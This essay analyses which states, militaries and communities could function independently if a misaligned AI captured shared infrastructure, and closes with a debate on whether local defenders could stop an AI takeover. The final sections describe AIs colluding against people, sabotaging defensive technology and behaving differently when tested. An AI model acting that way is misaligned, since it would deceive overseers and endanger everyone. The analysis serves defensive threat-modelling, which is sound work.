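Officials can keep a captured service switched off for longer if some centers of power never relied on it. Such centers exist, but each is independent only for certain functions and for a limited time. A missile submarine can carry out its orders for months without help from shore, but it can't feed a city. New Zealand grows far more food than its people eat, yet it imports all its diesel.

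### An audit with three tests

For a given function and period, a center is independent of others if it passes three tests:

- **Own instance:** it could keep working if the systems that other centers use stopped.
- **Own design:** a flaw in the products that other centers use would not affect it.
- **Own supply:** it could get fuel, parts and skills for the whole period from sources that others don't share.

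The answers in the table are judgments from public evidence, and a secret dependency or fallback could change any of them.

| Candidate, function and period | Own instance | Own design | Own supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: satellite timing, one year | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| China: government computers, one year | Yes | Partly, because many run Linux | Yes, because existing machines keep working |
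| China: making advanced chips, five years | Yes | Partly | No |
| Russia: domestic internet, one week | Probably | Partly | Yes |
| Schleswig-Holstein, Germany: government email, one year | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Missile submarines: retaliation, three months | Yes | Depends on the country | Yes |
| New Zealand: basic food, one year | Yes | Partly | Only with severe fuel rationing |
| Communities that live off the land: feeding themselves, indefinitely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

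Only the communities that live off the land pass every test with no time limit.

### China's parallel systems

China has gone further than any other large state in building its own versions of services that most countries share. *BeiDou Support Tops 98 Pct of China's H1 Phone Shipments* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026) reports that more than 98% of the 133 million phones shipped in China in the first half of 2026 could use the country's BeiDou navigation satellites. Most new phones can also use GPS, so losing either system would make little difference to their owners.

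Chinese companies also run the country's main clouds. The BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* names Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as the largest providers. The 2024 CrowdStrike failure hit only "tens of thousands" of installations in China, mostly in foreign firms' local offices, according to Feng in the South China Morning Post. Some guests at international hotel chains couldn't check in.

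Government computers are less separate than they look. In August 2026, the Ministry of State Security told some state-linked bodies to remove a customized version of Windows 10 from their computers months ahead of schedule, according to unnamed sources in *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan* (2026). The likely replacements include Kylin, a Chinese operating system. Red Hot Cyber's *China unveils KylinOS11 with AI integration* (2025) reports that Kylin runs on Linux, a free operating system whose core is maintained jointly by programmers around the world.

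In spring 2026, those programmers fixed a serious flaw that had been in the kernel since 2017. It affected all major versions of Linux, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026). HKUST(GZ)'s *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* lists Amazon's and Red Hat's systems from the United States and openEuler from China among those affected. The makers of deepin, another Chinese system, urged their users to update. Kylin's kernel dates from the affected years, so it probably had the flaw too.

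The flaw helped only someone who already had access to a machine, so the flaw alone would not have let anyone break into every government at once. But for more than eight years, rival states that shared no running system had the same weakness in their computers.

The same goes for cryptography. The customized Windows supported Chinese encryption methods in place of Microsoft's usual ones, according to Business Today's *China moves to replace Microsoft Windows from state agencies*. China's main public-key standard, SM2, uses elliptic curves, as many Western methods do, so a general way to break elliptic-curve cryptography would defeat both SM2 and those Western methods.

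Huawei's phone system, HarmonyOS, is further removed from Western designs. It ran on more than 55 million phones by the end of March 2026 but had only 16% of the Chinese market in late 2025, compared with 61% for Android and 22% for Apple's iOS, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei's HarmonyOS on more than 55m phones* (2026). Windows accounted for about 88% of China's desktop web traffic in July 2026, Business Today reports. These figures mostly describe consumers, and they suggest that a flaw in Windows or Android would disrupt much of Chinese life even if it affected no ministries.

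### Why 35% of the tools doesn't make 35% of a chip

China's independence is weakest in supply. Chinese-made machines accounted for about 35% of the equipment in the country's chip factories in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). The official target was 30%.

A chip factory needs every kind of machine, so its independence depends on the kind that is hardest to replace. CNews' *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026) puts China's domestic share above 40% for machines that etch silicon or coat it with thin films, but at only 25% for measuring equipment and 18% for lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. The loss of foreign lithography machines alone would stop most new production lines.

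China is working to close that gap. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun making immersion lithography machines, which print through a layer of water to get finer patterns. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) relays a report that the company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. China also has a prototype of the more advanced type that only ASML sells, but production is years away.

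Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that the memory maker YMTC wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese, though its advanced products still depend on foreign tools. Domestic toolmaking hardly matters in a one-year crisis, because factories can keep using the machines they have until parts wear out. Over five years, it could determine whether China could replace its computers.

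### Russia's attempts to run its internet alone

A 2019 Russian law requires internet providers to prepare to run the country's network without the rest of the world. In one test in December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign websites and apps for about a day. A regional test that short can't show whether banks, factories and ministries across Russia would keep working through a month of isolation.

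To control traffic, the Russian state has had providers install filtering equipment that the communications regulator manages centrally. This makes Russia more independent of foreign networks, but it also makes domestic networks all depend on the regulator's controls. Whoever captured those controls could cut off or slow users throughout the country.

Russia has already seen how a domestic system can fail for everyone at once. On 30 January 2024, a fault in the security keys for the .ru domain made many Russian websites unreachable for several hours, even though nobody abroad had disconnected them.

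Russia has its own navigation satellites, but it shares much of its software and hardware with other countries. Astra Linux, which many of its government offices use, is based on Debian, an international version of Linux. TSMC manufactured Russia's best-known processors, Elbrus and Baikal, until sanctions stopped it in 2022. Russia has since imported many chips through other countries. It could probably keep basic domestic services online for weeks if it were cut off from the rest of the world, but it would struggle to replace the equipment they run on.

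### European governments leave some American software

Europeans mostly worry that the US government could order American companies to cut off a customer. The usual example is the International Criminal Court, whose chief prosecutor reportedly lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German product.

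Several governments have started to leave as well, with mixed results.

| Government | What it moved or planned to move | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein | More than 40,000 mailboxes by October 2025, and about 80% of office computers outside the tax authority to LibreOffice, a free office package, by December | Computers whose specialist programs needed Microsoft Office |
| Austria's armed forces | About 16,000 computers to LibreOffice by autumn 2025 | Microsoft Office for staff who could show they needed it |
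| Denmark's digital ministry | Began moving staff to LibreOffice in 2025 | Microsoft products across most of the government |
| France | A plan from January 2026 to replace Teams and Zoom with a French video service by 2027, and one from April to move ministries from Windows to Linux | Windows on most ministries' computers when the plan came out |

These numbers are small beside Microsoft 365's 450 million paid seats. DCNews' *China renunță la Windows 10 în favoarea unui sistem local de operare* describes the European Union as still heavily dependent on foreign, mainly American, suppliers of software and cloud services.

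If these governments all switch to LibreOffice and Linux, they will have that software in common. Europe as a whole would still be better off, because a flaw in Microsoft's software would no longer affect everyone. This comes close to the 2003 proposal that no operating system should run on more than half of a government's machines.

In January 2026 Amazon opened a European cloud in Germany with its own staff and identity service. Amazon says this cloud could keep running if cut off from the rest of the company. If Amazon is right, it passes the first test, but it has the same design and owner as the rest of Amazon's cloud.

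### The costs of independence and the pull back

A separate system is more expensive because fewer users share the cost. Fewer engineers also look for its flaws. Building on Linux saves a country from writing millions of lines of code, so states that want independence from American companies often end up sharing a design with them.

Suppose running its own payment system would cost Orland $50 million a year more than using a shared one. The shared system has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost Orland $1 billion, so a separate system would avoid an average of $20 million a year in losses. Because that is less than the extra $50 million, the treasury would be right to refuse to fund a separate system on financial grounds.

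But Orland's allies would also benefit if Orland could still help them during the failure. If that help were worth $500 million to each of four allies, the average benefit would rise to $60 million a year, more than the system costs. The allies have no reason to pay unless someone asks them to, so governments that each consider only their own budgets will buy less independence than would be best for them all.

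Separate systems also tend to reconnect because their users have to work with outsiders. Munich spent about a decade moving some 15,000 computers to Linux. In 2017, after complaints about compatibility and other problems, its city council voted to return to Windows.

China has the same difficulty. Its ministries are removing Windows, but ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to the Bloomberg report on the Windows order. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026) finds that demand for AI is helping Microsoft stay in China, where its business is otherwise shrinking. Companies outside mainland China can also reconnect by buying from Chinese suppliers. CNews relays Chinese claims that an etching machine from China's AMEC has passed tests at TSMC. If TSMC bought it in quantity, Taiwan's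 factories would share a supplier with China's.

Separation can still be useful. A ministry can keep a spare system for a few essential functions and use the shared one for everything else. Its staff then have to keep practicing with the spare, or nobody will know how to run it once the people who do retire.

### Missile submarines

Navies designed missile submarines to survive the loss of everything on shore. The reactor can run for twenty years or more without refueling, the crew makes oxygen and fresh water from seawater, and onboard instruments track the vessel's position without satellites. Food usually limits how long a patrol can last. American patrols average 77 days, and some recent British ones have lasted more than 200.

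The submarines of different countries are less independent of each other. British submarines carry American Trident missiles, which come from a stock that both navies share and are serviced at a base in the US state of Georgia. A hidden flaw in Trident could therefore disable both forces, even though their submarines are different. France builds its own missiles, so for an attacker looking for design flaws, the American, British and French submarine forces are closer to two targets than three.

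A submarine depends little on supply during a patrol, but it eventually needs a dock, spare parts and a new crew, so its independence ends within months unless its own side still holds a port. Other warships depend on deliveries much sooner. A nuclear-powered aircraft carrier also has fuel for decades, but it takes on food and jet fuel from supply ships every week or so.

Hiding also makes it hard for a submarine to work with anyone. It can receive short messages while submerged, but transmitting may reveal its position. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, and apparently neither crew had known the other was there.

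### Islands and countries that export food

Several researchers have asked which countries could keep a functioning society through a global catastrophe. Nick King and Aled Jones (2021) compared countries by their isolation, farmland, energy and ability to manufacture things, and picked New Zealand, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2023) compared how 38 island countries would fare after a nuclear war whose smoke blocked sunlight. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did well, though Boyd and Wilson noted that Australia's military alliances might make it a target.

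An AI that disabled infrastructure wouldn't block sunlight, so a worldwide loss of electricity and industry is a better test here than a loss of sunlight. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) estimated how such a loss would affect harvests, using a statistical model that related yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat to fertilizer, pesticides, machinery and irrigation. Depending on the crop, estimated yields fell by 15 to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, and by 35 to 48% once the stocks were gone.

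Losses reached 75% in parts of Europe and the Americas but were much smaller in most African countries, because farmers there use fewer industrial inputs. Those countries might still not have enough to eat, since many import grain and their yields are already low. The model covers only growing the food, and getting it to a city of ten million without fuel or refrigeration could be harder.

New Zealand has an unusually large food surplus. Wilson and other researchers estimated in 2023 that its main food exports contain nearly four times as much energy as its population eats. Even if production fell by half, everyone could still be fed. But much of that food is milk, which requires milking machines, tankers and drying plants. The country's only oil refinery closed in 2022, and no domestic source could quickly replace imported diesel. The government would have to reserve the remaining diesel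 for farms and food deliveries, and might have to turn some pasture over to wheat and potatoes, which need less processing.

Other food exporters have other gaps. Brazil, for example, imports more than 80% of its fertilizer. If those imports stopped, its next harvest might be fine, but the one after that might be much smaller.

A refuge may still be a weak opponent. New Zealand has fewer than 10,000 regular military personnel and no combat jets. It could preserve a working government, universities and a few million people who might later help others rebuild. It would be one more center for an AI to defeat, though probably an easy one if the AI had already beaten the large powers.

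### Communities that barely use modern infrastructure

The campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted peoples in 2025, most of them in the Amazon. A worldwide loss of electricity would not interrupt anything they do. Hundreds of millions of small farmers use some modern goods but could grow at least part of their own food without them.

These communities might keep humanity alive, but in most cases they would not increase the number of power centers an AI would have to defeat to take control, because they have little force and no shared way to make decisions.

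The Taliban are the best evidence against dismissing poorly equipped groups entirely. They fought the United States and its allies for twenty years and took over Afghanistan in 2021. In 2025 their government shut down the country's internet for about two days and stayed in power, although the shutdown disrupted flights and banks. But their victory depended on an organization, on shelter and supplies from abroad, and on an enemy that could go home. An AI trying to control the whole world might have nowhere to withdraw to and might be less troubled by losses.

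### Buterin's case for local defense

These candidates are independent but mostly weak or short of supplies. In July 2025, people discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, debated whether many local defenders could still stop an AI. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

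In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the attacker enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and disease sensors. He thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose, though he doesn't expect a clean victory for humans.

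Buterin's defense has three preconditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
- Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defenses at once.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks governments might combine local and open-source technology, or might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American company that sells data and military software.

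He expects defenders to beat hackers eventually, because developers with superhuman tools could find a program's dangerous flaws before releasing it. He admits that most security experts are less optimistic. The evidence from 2026 is against him in the short run, since AI has been finding flaws much faster than people fix them. But those flaws are mostly in old code, and his prediction is about critical systems that developers rebuild with much better tools.

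On persuasion, he wants people to have AI advisers that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. If the outcome of a crisis depended on a few decisions, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company staff to have such advisers.

### The reply that local forces would still lose

Replying in comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's preconditions could prevent a sudden, total victory but denies that they would prevent the AI from winning a war. Even if no AI could hack France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones that the AI had built with the industry of both the United States and China.

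A simple model of combat helps to separate strength from independence. In Lanchester's square law, which dates from the First World War, each side destroys enemy units at a rate proportional to its own remaining size. If forces of equal quality fight to the end and the larger starts with A units and the smaller with B, the larger has

√(A² − B²)

units left. Suppose ten countries each have a force of size 1, and an AI has one of size 4. If the AI fights them one at a time, it beats all ten and has about 2.4 left. If they fight together, they win and have about 9.2 left. The AI needs a force of only about 3.2 to beat the ten countries separately, but more than 10 to beat them together.

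The model shows why local independence isn't enough, although real wars are messier and defenders on their own ground usually do better than this. The ten countries need some way to combine their forces, such as shared communications, and an AI that captured those communications could go back to fighting them one at a time. A second communications system with a separate design would help them more than a somewhat larger army in each country. If the AI's force were 20, the ten would lose even together, which is the situation Kokotajlo has in mind.

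### What the defenders would share

Kokotajlo's army is so large because he assumes that misaligned AIs (AIs with goals their makers didn't intend) control both American and Chinese industry and work together. If the two countries' forces ran on AIs that wouldn't cooperate with each other, France could have a very powerful ally. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, suggests that even one government might buy AI from several companies and run different military units on different systems.

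Finnveden doubts that this would be enough, because separately developed AIs might all be misaligned and agree to divide the spoils. The researcher Abram Demski adds that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. He also points out that people would rely on AIs to develop the defensive technology. If the best AIs were allied, they could leave out the defenses that would stop them, or build poor versions.

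Tom Davidson is more hopeful. He asks why a misaligned AI would side with other AIs rather than with people. An AI that sided with people could expose the others. People can back their promises with courts and contracts, while AIs planning a takeover have to trust partners who are also breaking the rules. Finnveden thinks such deals are worth offering but doubts that people would offer enough. He also expects very capable AIs to arrange to keep some bargaining power over one another.

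They also disagree about timing. Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, but he would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader. Davidson replies that building physical infrastructure and taking over the world could take years, so a six-month gap might not matter. Buterin acknowledges that his case is stronger the longer advanced AI takes to arrive.

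Despite these disagreements, Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI. Their forecasts differ largely because Buterin imagines defenders with separate commanders, software and advisers, while Kokotajlo expects nearly all the capable AIs to come from two allied projects. In the 2026 missile-launch experiment, AI programmers from different companies often made the same mistakes. This gives some support to Demski's concern, though making the same mistake in geometry is very different from sharing a goal.

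Governments could test defensive AIs from different developers for joint failures before trusting them, as they could with separately written programs. Frequent joint failures would be a clear warning, but a low rate would be weaker evidence of independence, because AIs that intended to cooperate against people would have good reason to behave differently during the test.
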